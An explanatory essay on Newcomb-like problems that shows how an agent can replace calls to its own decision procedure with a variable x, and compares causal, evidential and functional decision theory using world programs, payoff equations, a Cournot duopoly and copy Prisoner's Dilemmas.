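# Solving for one's own choice: replacing a decision procedure's output with a variable in Newcomb-like problems

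## Why does an agent that is predicted end up reasoning in a circle?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. In most of its problems, the world responds to a choice only after the agent has made it. In a Newcomb-like problem, another party predicts the choice beforehand and acts on the prediction, so the agent's payoff depends on its choice through both the act itself and the prediction. One proposal is to write a variable for the choice in both places and solve for its best value, because an agent that tries to calculate each option's payoff directly tends not to finish.

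### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

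| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the rows within each column. The money is already in place, and in either column the second row is better by $1,000. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it.

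The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave rich. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich. On their view, one-boxers were lucky to face a full box and gave up $1,000 by not taking the other box too.

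Each argument corresponds to a decision theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome, so it takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had performed, so it takes only one. Nozick reported that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem, with each half thinking the other silly. According to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, he favoured taking two boxes and Newcomb favoured taking one. Philosophers have still not settled the question.

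### The same problem as a program

The story does not explain how the predictor predicts so accurately. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, mention this as a reason to distrust such stories, since a scenario without details may turn out to be incoherent. If the agent is a program, the missing details can be filled in, because anyone who has its source code can run it and see what it does.

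*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a version of Newcomb's problem in a few lines of code. It has one function for the world and one for the agent, and the agent can read the source of both. The version below puts the predictor on a separate line. A is the agent's decision procedure, P is the predictor, and U is the world program, which describes the whole situation and returns the agent's payoff. An output of 1 means taking one box, and 2 means taking both.

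```
1  U():
2      predicted = P(A)
3      opaque = 1000000 if predicted == 1 else 0
4      chosen = A(U)
5      return opaque + (1000 if chosen == 2 else 0)
6  P(A): return the output of A(U)
```

P has the source code of A, and A has the source code of U and P. Line 6 specifies what P returns but not how P finds it. P might run A step by step, or prove something about A without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 as long as both work properly.

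U takes no input and has no chance element, so if A is also deterministic, A's output and the payoff are both fixed. This makes it awkward to speak of A's options. Yet a procedure that compares its options seems to need counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something false were true. Suppose A in fact returns 1. Then "if A returned 2, the payoff would be $1,000" is an unusually strong counterfactual, because a deterministic program with the same input could no more return something else than 6288 + 1048 could equal something other than 7336.

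### Running in circles

Suppose A's designer wants it to return whichever choice pays more. A then needs the payoff, which depends on what is in the opaque box. The contents of the box depend on the prediction, and the prediction is A's output, which is what A is supposed to compute.

The most obvious way to find out what a program does is to run it. Let P work by running A, and let A work by running U:

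```
A(U) runs U(), which runs P(A), which runs A(U), which runs U(), ...
```

No copy of U in this chain ever gets past line 2. Making the computer faster only makes the chain grow faster.

P is only one cause of the circle. If we delete line 2 and put any fixed sum in the opaque box, an A that runs U will still call itself at line 4. Nobody worries about this in a world without predictors, because line 4 is clearly where the choice goes in, so the designer has A try 1 and then 2 there and compare the results. The predictor adds a second call to A, hidden inside P, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether A should substitute 1 and 2 for that call as well.

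The regress arises only when A is written to compute the consequences of its choice by running the world. If A ignores payoffs and consists of the single instruction "return 2", P runs it, gets 2 and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent collects $1,000.

The Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same circle with a second player in place of the predictor. In early 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better against either move by the opponent (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium,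 meaning a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

If the opponent is an exact copy of A with the same input, the two outputs must match, so payoffs of 5 and 0 can no longer occur. A gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The four payoffs have the same order as in Newcomb's table, with cooperation corresponding to one-boxing and the copy's move to the prediction. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that Brams in 1975 and Lewis in 1979 had already pointed out how close the two problems are. The disagreement over Newcomb's problem also carries over. A causal decision theorist defects on the grounds that A's choice cannot causally affect the copy's move.

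If agent A runs a copy of itself to find out what the copy will do, that copy runs another copy to find out the same thing, and so on. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call simulating the other agent a "natural-seeming strategy" but drop it for this reason.

### Source code is easy, output is hard

A program can contain its own source code without needing an endless series of nested copies, so this kind of self-reference is not what causes the circle. A technique called quining divides the program into instructions and a block of data that holds the text of those instructions. The instructions write the data out twice, first in quotation marks and then without them, and the result is the complete program. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows more generally that a program can obtain its own source code and use it in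 any further computation. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this theorem when they argue that the self-reference in their theory is harmless. They add that an agent can have a variable standing for its output without knowing the output's value.

Quining yields a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates with its copy without entering the regress. CliqueBot compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. This comparison takes a short and predictable time. But because CliqueBot never works out what the opponent will do, two CliqueBots whose programmers used different schemes for encoding source code as numbers will defect against each other, although they are the same program in every respect that matters to the game.

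So A can have the whole text of U, including A's own text. But it cannot read the payoff from a finished run of U before choosing, because a run of U includes a run of A. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contains a more general version of this point. Its example agent, Emmy, is part of the environment she reasons about, so she is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. In the six lines above, the text of U is short enough for A to store, but the reasoning is still circular.

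### Cutting the chain

A time limit would guarantee that A finishes, but the simulation would still contribute nothing to its choice. Suppose A runs U for at most a million steps and returns a default if it has no result by then. The copy of A inside the simulation has a million steps of its own and starts a little later, so the outer A runs out of time first. It then returns the default its designer chose, whatever the payoffs are. If the default is 1, a predictor with enough time to run A to the end fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000, whereas if the default is 2, the agent gets $1,000.

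Game theorists sometimes build a default move into the rules for programs that never halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), in which programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code, assumes that either every program is certain to halt or the rules assign a default move, such as defection, to one that does not. This makes every game well defined, but it does not help a looping program choose well.

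A cleverer way to break the circle is to stop the simulation at random. Kovarik and colleagues describe Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019), a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so at ε = 1% the chain runs to about a hundred levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each program above copies the one below it, so both real players cooperate.

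This does more than the time limit, because the program's behaviour now depends on the opponent's. Against a program that always defects, it defects too, except in the 1% of cases where it runs no simulation. Against its own copy, the answer still comes from the line that ends the recursion. If that line were changed from "cooperate" to "defect", both players would defect and get 1 each instead of 3. With more players, the simulations can also multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers a program that simulates two others, each with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one for any ε below one half.

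### What the halting problem rules out

Readers who know some computer science often object that the predictor is impossible, since no program can predict what programs do. They are thinking of a theorem about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. *The Halting Problem*, a university explainer, defines a yes-or-no problem as decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input in finite time. The halting problem is undecidable, so no P can correctly predict every program.

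P can still predict this A if A is certain to stop within T steps, because P can run it for T steps and read off the output. *Computability and complexity* makes the same observation that anyone who knows an upper limit on how long a program can take, if it halts at all, can learn whether it halts by simulating it for that long. People, and any machine that has to act by a deadline, choose in bounded time, so the theorem does not rule out predicting them, though practical obstacles might.

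When running time is bounded, at most one of the agent A and the predictor P can learn the other's output by running it. A step-by-step simulation of a program takes at least as many steps as the program itself, plus some overhead. If P runs A to the end, P therefore takes longer than A. If A also ran P to the end, A would take longer than P, which is a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the one that can run the other. Giving A more time does not change this as long as the predictor's budget is still larger.

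A can still read in line 6 that P returns A's output and conclude, without running anything, that the values in lines 2 and 4 must be equal.

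## How does replacing one's own output with a variable produce an equation?

Once A has concluded that the prediction and the act are the same number, it can call that number x and work out the payoff in terms of x without first knowing its value. In a March 2012 LessWrong discussion thread, *"Logical decision theories"?*, a reader compared this to throwing a stone as far as possible. A stone thrown over level ground at a fixed speed v and launch angle x travels v² sin(2x)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance is greatest when x is 45 degrees, and the thrower can work that out without predicting which angle they will choose.

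### The six steps

For an agent that faces a predictor, the method goes like this:

1. Write the world program U, including the predictor's code.
2. Find each call to A, including any call inside the predictor.
3. Replace each of those calls with the placeholder x.
4. Simplify until the payoff is an expression in x, with no calls to A left.
5. Compute U(x) for every option.
6. Output the option with the highest value.

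These steps are the whole of A. In the Newcomb program from the previous section, line 4 calls A openly. Line 2 calls P(A), and line 6 defines P(A) as the output of A(U), so there is a second call inside the predictor. Replacing both gives a shorter program:

```
1  U(x):
2      predicted = x
3      opaque = 1000000 if predicted == 1 else 0
4      chosen = x
5      return opaque + (1000 if chosen == 2 else 0)
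```

Line 6 is gone because nothing calls P any more. The endless chain is gone too, because no A is left to start another run of U. The new program finishes after five lines for either value of x.

Simplifying leaves the payoff equation, which gives the payoff as a function of x:

U(x) = (1,000,000 if x = 1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if x = 2, otherwise 0)

So U(1) = 1,000,000 and U(2) = 1,000, and A outputs 1.

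We can check this answer against the original program, with the calls to A put back. At line 2, P runs A. A goes through its six steps, which take only two short runs of U(x), and returns 1, so line 3 puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. At line 4, A repeats the same steps and returns 1. The agent collects $1,000,000, the value A computed for that option.

The other value, U(2) = 1,000, describes a run that could never happen, because A is deterministic. Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments has to make sense of such conditionals. They discuss two ways to do this, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search. The six steps use something simpler,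 an ordinary function U(x), which has a value at x = 2 whether or not anyone passes it a 2, just as the formula for the stone gives a distance for angles at which nobody throws.

This makes the arithmetic harmless, but the result depends heavily on step 3, because replacing only some of the calls would produce a different function.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

Suppose P works out A's output correctly but then, with probability 1 − p, reports the other option. Since 3 − x turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, line 2 becomes:

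```
2      predicted = x with probability p, otherwise 3 - x
```

The payoff now depends partly on chance, so step 5 computes its average. An agent that takes one box gets the $1,000,000 when the predictor is right. An agent that takes both boxes gets the $1,000,000 when the predictor is wrong, plus $1,000 in any case:

U(1) = 1,000,000p

U(2) = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

Taking one box pays more when 1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. Collecting the terms in p gives 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, the 50.05% in the previous section.

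| Accuracy p | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is this close to 1/2 only because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the opaque box holds either M or nothing and the transparent box holds m, the threshold is 1/2 + m/(2M). With $500,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. With $1,000,000 in it, the agent would gain nothing by one-boxing even if the predictor were perfect.

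The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. If it's right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, then by the same algebra, taking one box pays more when p₁ + p₂ > 1.001. A predictor that writes down "one box" for everybody has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the agent should take both boxes. Yet this predictor is right 99% of the time if 99% of the people it meets are one-boxers. The agent therefore can't set p from overall accuracy alone and needs to know how the prediction would vary with x.

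### Which quantities depend on x?

A causal decision theorist can use the same algebra and get the opposite answer. *The Calculus of Newcomb's Problem*, another LessWrong post, has the two calculations side by side for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Let d be 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The causal decision theorist treats the amount in the opaque box as a constant B, because the choice can no longer affect it. The payoff is then

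B + 1,000d

which rises with d, so two-boxing is best whatever B is. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses its procedure's output everywhere that the procedure is computed, so the amount in the opaque box depends on d as well. On average that box holds 990,000(1 − d) + 10,000d. Adding the $1,000 for two-boxing gives

990,000 − 979,000d

which falls as d rises, so one-boxing is best. Calculus adds little here, since there are only two options and no slope between them that matters. But the two formulas show exactly where the theories part. For the causal decision theorist, going from one box to two is worth $1,000. For the functional decision theorist it costs $979,000.

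The reader with the stone had noticed this too. In *"Logical decision theories"?*, the reader treated the contents of the boxes as functions of the choice in the one-boxer's payoffs and as unknown constants in the two-boxer's. The reader concluded that the two sides merely translate an ambiguous English story into mathematics differently.

But a causal decision theorist can accept every line of the world program, including line 6, and still keep B constant. They agree that agents who return 1 will find a full box, but deny that this is a reason to return 1. So both sides understand the story and disagree about which function an agent should maximise.

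Algebra can't settle that disagreement. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay critical of FDT, FDT's defenders judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, the function with d in both places is the right one, because its two values are the average amounts that one-boxers and two-boxers receive. Someone who judges each act separately, with the boxes already filled, has no reason to use those averages. The six steps give a one-boxer a definite calculation that ends in one-boxing, not just the observation that one-boxers get rich.

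### Playing against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the world program calls A twice and has no separate predictor:

```
U():
    mine = A(U)
    theirs = A(U)
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

With the payoffs from the previous section, the function in the last line looks up A's payoff in this table:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
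| A defects | 5 | 1 |

Replacing both calls with x turns the last line into payoff(x, x), so only the outcomes where both players make the same choice remain. U(cooperate) = 3 and U(defect) = 1, so A cooperates.

An agent using this method cooperates with an exact copy of itself in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because by definition both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 5,000,000 would not change the answer.

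The payoff equation above counts only one player's payoff, so it doesn't assume that the player cares about its copy. The variable x appears twice because the same procedure makes both moves. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 LessWrong series by the user orthonormal, uses the same payoff rule in a tournament where programmers submit programs that can read each other's source code. A program may meet exact copies of itself and cannot tell whether it is the original, but its programmer receives only what the original wins.

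The two calls must also receive the same input. If each program's input includes whether it is player 1 or player 2, A could return different outputs in the two positions. Using a single x for both calls then requires a further argument that the position doesn't affect A's output.

Using the same variable x for both players' moves leaves out the outcomes where their moves differ, which can lead to a worse result. Suppose a game pays each player 10 if their moves differ and nothing if they match. Then U(x) = 0 for both options, and two copies that each output the same fixed x will never get the 10.

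### Two equations that are easy to confuse

"Solving for x" could mean either of two calculations. In the payoff equation, x can be any of the options, and the agent looks for the value that makes U(x) largest. A consistency equation has the form x = F(x), where F(x) is what the procedure returns when the predictor has predicted x. The agent, or anyone else studying the procedure, looks for a fixed point, which is a value of x that makes the two sides equal. If x is a fixed point, a prediction of x would be correct, but this has no direct connection with how much the agent earns.

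In Newcomb's problem, solving x = F(x) and maximising the payoff equation can give different answers. Suppose F takes the prediction as given and picks the better act. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either prediction, so F(1) = F(2) = 2. The only solution of x = F(x) is then x = 2, and the agent gets $1,000. The payoff is highest at x = 1, where the agent gets $1,000,000. The same happens in the copy Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the better reply to either move, so defection is the only fixed point of "reply as well as possible to the predicted move", and both players get 1. Maximising payoff(x, x) gives them 3 each.

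The six-step procedure also has a consistency equation, but it is trivial because none of the steps takes a particular prediction as input. In Newcomb's problem the procedure returns 1 whatever the prediction, so F(1) = F(2) = 1 and the only fixed point is 1. This is why the check against the original program gave the right result.

The reader on LessWrong, who had written game code for aiming a gun, gave the case of an enemy who can predict perfectly where the gun will point. This case is a good test of the difference between the equations. In a version with invented numbers, a target stands in a corridor, 1 metre from the closed end, and can run up to 2 metres before a shell lands, so it can reach any point between 0 and 3 metres from the closed end. The gunner aims at a point x in that range, and the target runs to whichever end of the range is farther from x. The shell does more damage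 the closer it lands to the target.

To use the payoff equation, the gunner writes the miss distance as the larger of x and 3 − x. This is smallest at x = 1.5, where the shell misses by 1.5 metres. If the gunner aimed at the target's present position, x = 1, the shell would miss by 2 metres.

Now suppose the gunner's rule is to aim where the target will be. The aim x must then equal F(x), the place the target runs to when it foresees x. But F(x) is 3 for any x below 1.5 and 0 for any x above it. At exactly 1.5, the target runs to either 0 or 3. So no x satisfies the equation, even though the best available shot is at 1.5. A gunner who starts by aiming at 1 and keeps correcting will aim at 3, then 0, then 3 again, without end.

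An equation with x on both sides can still have a single solution. For example, subtracting x/2 from both sides of x = 1 + x/2 gives x/2 = 1, so x = 2. A procedure that instead starts from 0 and keeps putting the result back into the right-hand side gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and runs forever, approaching 2 without reaching it. The equation x = x can't select an output, because every value satisfies it.

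### Why there is always a best option

If A has finitely many options and U(x) is a number for each of them, then U(x) has a highest value. A can find it by computing U(x) for each option in turn and keeping the largest so far. With k options, this takes k runs of the program and k − 1 comparisons. The predictor can't interfere with this, because by step 5 it is just part of the formula for U(x).

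A consistency equation may have no solution, even when there are only two options. If a procedure takes both boxes when the prediction is one box, and one box when the prediction is both, then F(1) = 2 and F(2) = 1, so neither value is a fixed point.

The guarantee for the payoff equation has conditions. If two options have the same value, A needs a rule for choosing between them, such as "take the one that comes first on the list". The rule has to be part of A's code so that every copy breaks the tie the same way. If each copy tossed its own coin, their outputs could differ, and a single x would no longer stand for all of them.

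U(x) must also return a value. Replacing the calls to A removes the circularity through A, but the world program might contain another infinite loop, in which case step 5 would never finish.

With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. If an agent names any whole number n from 1 upwards and receives 1 − 1/n dollars, a larger number always pays more. The agent can get as close to a dollar as it likes, but no answer is best, so step 6 has nothing to output. This problem doesn't depend on prediction and arises for any theory that requires an agent to maximise.

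### Where the proposal comes from

Parts of the idea are older than the 2012 discussion. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed, and must choose an output string. It points out that "run the source code" doesn't answer the question of how to choose. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summarized his timeless decision theory (TDT) as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. On that view, the agent has a reason to replace both the call inside the predictor and the call that produces the act, since they are the same computation. Commenters in *"Logical decision theories"?* also credited Gary Drescher, who had worked on a theory of this kind before LessWrong existed.

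In that thread, orthonormal had asked for a name for theories that do better than causal decision theory. The reader who gave the plain algebraic version asked what to call a theory in which one writes the payoff as f(x) and finds its maximum with "regular school algebra". Orthonormal replied that all of these theories amount to calculating the payoffs and choosing the largest, but that calculating them involved a subtle complication.

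The first post of *Decision Theories* was meant to explain the complication. In it, orthonormal describes a "naive decision theory", which assumes a statement about its own output and tries to deduce the payoff from it, and shows that such a program can reason its way to a bad choice. In the comments, the reader objected that their own proposal was a different method. In that proposal, the agent treats itself as a black box and never analyses its own code. It replaces its source code with a symbol wherever the code appears in the problem, then tries different values for the symbol and keeps the one with the highest payoff. Orthonormal accepted the distinction and said that such a method belonged with causal and timeless decision theory. The reader was content to call it TDT.

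The second post of the series, from 6 April 2012, introduces substitution under the heading "Idea 3". Orthonormal uses it there for a narrower purpose, to work out a game's payoff table. The game's code takes the outputs of two programs and returns their payoffs. For every pair of possible outputs, the agent writes those outputs into the code in place of the two programs and records the resulting payoffs. Orthonormal stresses that each entry in the table is a simple mathematical object and doesn't depend on what either program really does. The agent then works out the opponent's output separately and chooses the best reply to it, so it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

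A commenter on the second post pointed out that the agent could also replace copies of its own code inside the opponent, and would then take one box. The post had already ended with a similar suggestion, "Idea 4", and warned that the most obvious way to carry it out has "two major flaws". The commenter wondered what could be wrong with a method that engineers use for almost everything, including aiming guns. Orthonormal answered that nothing is wrong with it in most engineering, and that the flaws matter only when a program's output might depend on itself.

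## Which occurrences of the procedure should be replaced?

Two firms sell the same product. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, every unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂ dollars, and production costs nothing. Both firms choose their quantities with the same decision procedure, and both know it.

The usual method in economics gives a variable only to a firm's own quantity. Firm 1 treats q₂ as a fixed number, although it doesn't know which number, and writes its profit as q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, this is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Only then does the firm use the fact that both quantities are the same number x:

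x = (12 − x)/2

The solution is x = 4. Each unit sells for $4 and each firm earns $16.

The six steps in the previous section replace both quantities with x from the start. Each firm's profit is then x(12 − 2x), which is highest at x = 3. Each unit sells for $6 and each firm earns $18.

The two calculations use the same facts in a different order. The first firm maximises and then sets the quantities equal, which gives a consistency equation. The second sets them equal and then maximises, which gives a payoff equation. Either firm can find fault with the other's answer:

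| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | $20.25 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | $13.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $16 |
| 3 | 4 | $15 |

If firm 2 is certain to make 3 units, firm 1 earns more by making 4.5. But any reasoning that leads firm 1 to make 4.5 units leads firm 2 to do the same, and then each earns $13.50. If both firms are making 4 units, a firm that cuts back to 3 on its own loses $1, but each gains $2 if they both cut back to 3.

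The example depends on the firms having the same procedure, not just the same costs. If firm 2 makes 2 units whatever happens, firm 1's profit is q₁(10 − q₁) and both methods give 5 as its best quantity. The methods give different answers only when the procedure's output also appears somewhere besides the agent's own act.

### A program that replaces only its own move

Orthonormal's series *Decision Theories* treats causal decision theory as a class of programs and not as a single one. The second post describes a member of that class for games in which each program can read the other's code. It works like this:

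1. Work out the game's payoff table by substitution, as in the previous section.
2. Try to prove what the opponent's program will return.
3. If there is a proof, return the best reply to that move.
4. If there isn't, return a default move that belongs to a Nash equilibrium.

Step 1 uses a separate variable for each player, and step 2 turns the opponent's variable into a constant. When the program looks for its proof, it can take into account that the opponent may have read its code before choosing, but it does so as if the opponent had studied some unrelated program. The opponent's move stays the same when the program compares its own moves in step 3.

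In Newcomb's problem, the opponent is the predictor. If the program proves that the prediction is "both boxes", its best reply is to take both. Orthonormal assumes a proof method that proves only truths, so the program can't prove that the prediction is "one box", because it would then take both boxes and make the prediction wrong. If the program finds no proof, it plays its part in an equilibrium, which is to take both boxes, since two-boxing pays more against either prediction. The program therefore takes both boxes whether or not it finds a proof, so a competent predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

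Two firms that use this program make 4 units each. If one of them could prove that its copy makes y units, it would make (12 − y)/2 units, and this must equal y.

The program does guarantee that an opponent can hold it below the payoff of its worst equilibrium only by accepting no more than the opponent would get in that equilibrium. Orthonormal also tried adding a rule that the program should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against identical code. The rule works, but orthonormal was dissatisfied with it because an exception for one game gives no guidance about others, such as games with three players.

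### Changing an act or changing a computation

Philosophers usually state causal decision theory without programs, for example by using a causal graph, which has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the act's node to a value, follows its outgoing arrows, and recalculates every node they reach. All other nodes keep their old probabilities. Judea Pearl, who developed this method, wrote the operation as do(ACT = a).

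Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, keeps the graphs but adds nodes for the outputs of abstract computations, including the agent's decision. In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent sets the node for its decision instead of the node for its physical act, so anything else that depends on the same computation changes too.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea in functional decision theory (FDT). Their graphs for Newcomb's problem look like this, apart from a node for the predictor's occasional errors, which neither theory changes:

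```
CDT
  predisposition --> ACT --> payoff
  predisposition --> prediction --> opaque box --> payoff

FDT
  output of FDT --> ACT --> payoff
  output of FDT --> prediction --> opaque box --> payoff
```

The graphs have the same shape. The CDT agent sets ACT, and no arrow leads from there to the prediction. The FDT agent sets the node on the left, and the arrows from it lead to both. As formulas, the two rules are:

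CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(ACT = a), obs]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(Pr, G, obs) = a)]

Here V is the payoff, and E is its average in the altered graph. Pr stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph and obs for what it has observed. In the second formula, FDT(Pr, G, obs) is the name of a node, so it serves as the placeholder x. Setting it to "one box" gives the opaque box a 0.99 probability of being full, and setting it to "both" gives 0.01. The average payoffs are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, as in the first section.

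The two formulas also use observations differently. When a CDT agent sees something new, it updates its probabilities, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a different node, the one for its procedure's output on that observation. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, prefer a version of FDT in which the variable is a whole policy.

The difference between CDT and FDT can be described with the distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one letter type, "a". A CDT agent changes one token, its own act here and now, while an FDT agent changes the type. In the world program from the previous sections, CDT replaces only the call in line 4, and FDT also replaces the call inside the predictor.

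The formula doesn't specify what depends on the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares first write a version of FDT with an operator called "true", which would take a logical statement and return the world as it would be if the statement held. They say that it isn't clear how to define this operator. Instead, they require someone to supply a graph G whose arrows already show these dependencies. They think that working out how to find such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

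### A gene is not a copy

An agent who replaced everything that is correlated with its choice would also go wrong. Nozick asked one-boxers what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases in which a choice is merely a symptom of something bad. In Yudkowsky's version of such a case, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum. Chewing gum gives some protection:

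| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum-chewers die more often than non-chewers because more of them have the gene, so learning that a friend has taken up gum would be bad news. Yet the friend is right to chew, since chewing lowers the risk whether or not the friend has the gene.

The gum problem's structure closely resembles that of Newcomb's problem, so many philosophers treat the two alike. Yudkowsky distinguishes them by asking what a causal decision theorist would do if they could make an unbreakable resolution in advance. Before the predictor has examined anyone, they would resolve to take only the opaque box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill it. But they would have no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because the resolution wouldn't change their genes.

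Using a placeholder leads to the same distinction. A predictor works out what the agent's procedure returns, but a gene doesn't. So when the agent writes x for its choice, the probability of having the gene stays the same, and the agent chews.

FDT also differs here from evidential decision theory, which leads to one-boxing too. An evidential agent lets everything correlated with its choice vary with that choice, unless further evidence explains the correlation away.

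Many cases fall between the gene and the exact copy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* discusses whether a person thinking of staying home on election day should imagine that only their own vote changes, or that the votes of everyone sufficiently similar change too. Suppose a candidate leads by 500 votes and 2,000 supporters are reasoning similarly. If the placeholder replaces only one vote, staying home doesn't change the result, but if it replaces all 2,000, the candidate loses. Deciding who is sufficiently similar requires judging how real people reason, and their reasoning has no explicit calls to A.

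### The money is already in place

Causal decision theorists accept FDT's arithmetic but object to the second placeholder. Replacing the call inside the predictor makes the opaque box's contents vary with x, but the agent cannot change them because the box is already filled. They argue that the agent should compare only outcomes its act could bring about, so the first section's argument for taking both boxes applies.

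David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, gave this argument a precise form. The agent lists "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things it cares about do and do not causally depend on its act. It works out what each act is worth under each hypothesis and takes the average, weighted by how probable the hypotheses are. Three hypotheses for Newcomb's problem are:

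| Hypothesis | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full whatever I do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty whatever I do | $0 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box is full only if I take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist gives the third row a probability of zero, because the act has no causal effect on what the box contains. If the third row had probability r, one-boxing would be better on average by 1,000,000r − 1,000 dollars, so anyone who gave it a probability above one in a thousand should take one box. Functional decision theorists agree that the act has no causal effect on the contents, and Yudkowsky and Soares say so about Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. She uses the numbers in the third row anyway (with a 1% allowance for error), because she doesn't think causal influence is the right test of what to vary.

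The objection has even more force when both boxes are transparent. In Gary Drescher's version, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. Fiona again puts the placeholder in two places, now for her output on seeing the second box full. If that output is "one box", she expects to find the second box full 99% of the time, and 1% of the time to find it empty and take the $1,000, so the average is $990,010. If it is "both", the average is $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal, calls recommendations like this insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent can see what is in the box, and what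 would have been there under another recommendation seems to him irrelevant to what it should do now.

Fiona's defenders reply that the causal decision theorist is imagining something incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare changing the act while keeping the prediction to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that dominance isn't a neutral argument, because it depends on the disputed question of what to hold fixed. One act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better with everything relevant held fixed. Two-boxing dominates if the agent holds the prediction fixed, but it is worse if the agent holds fixed the match between prediction and act.

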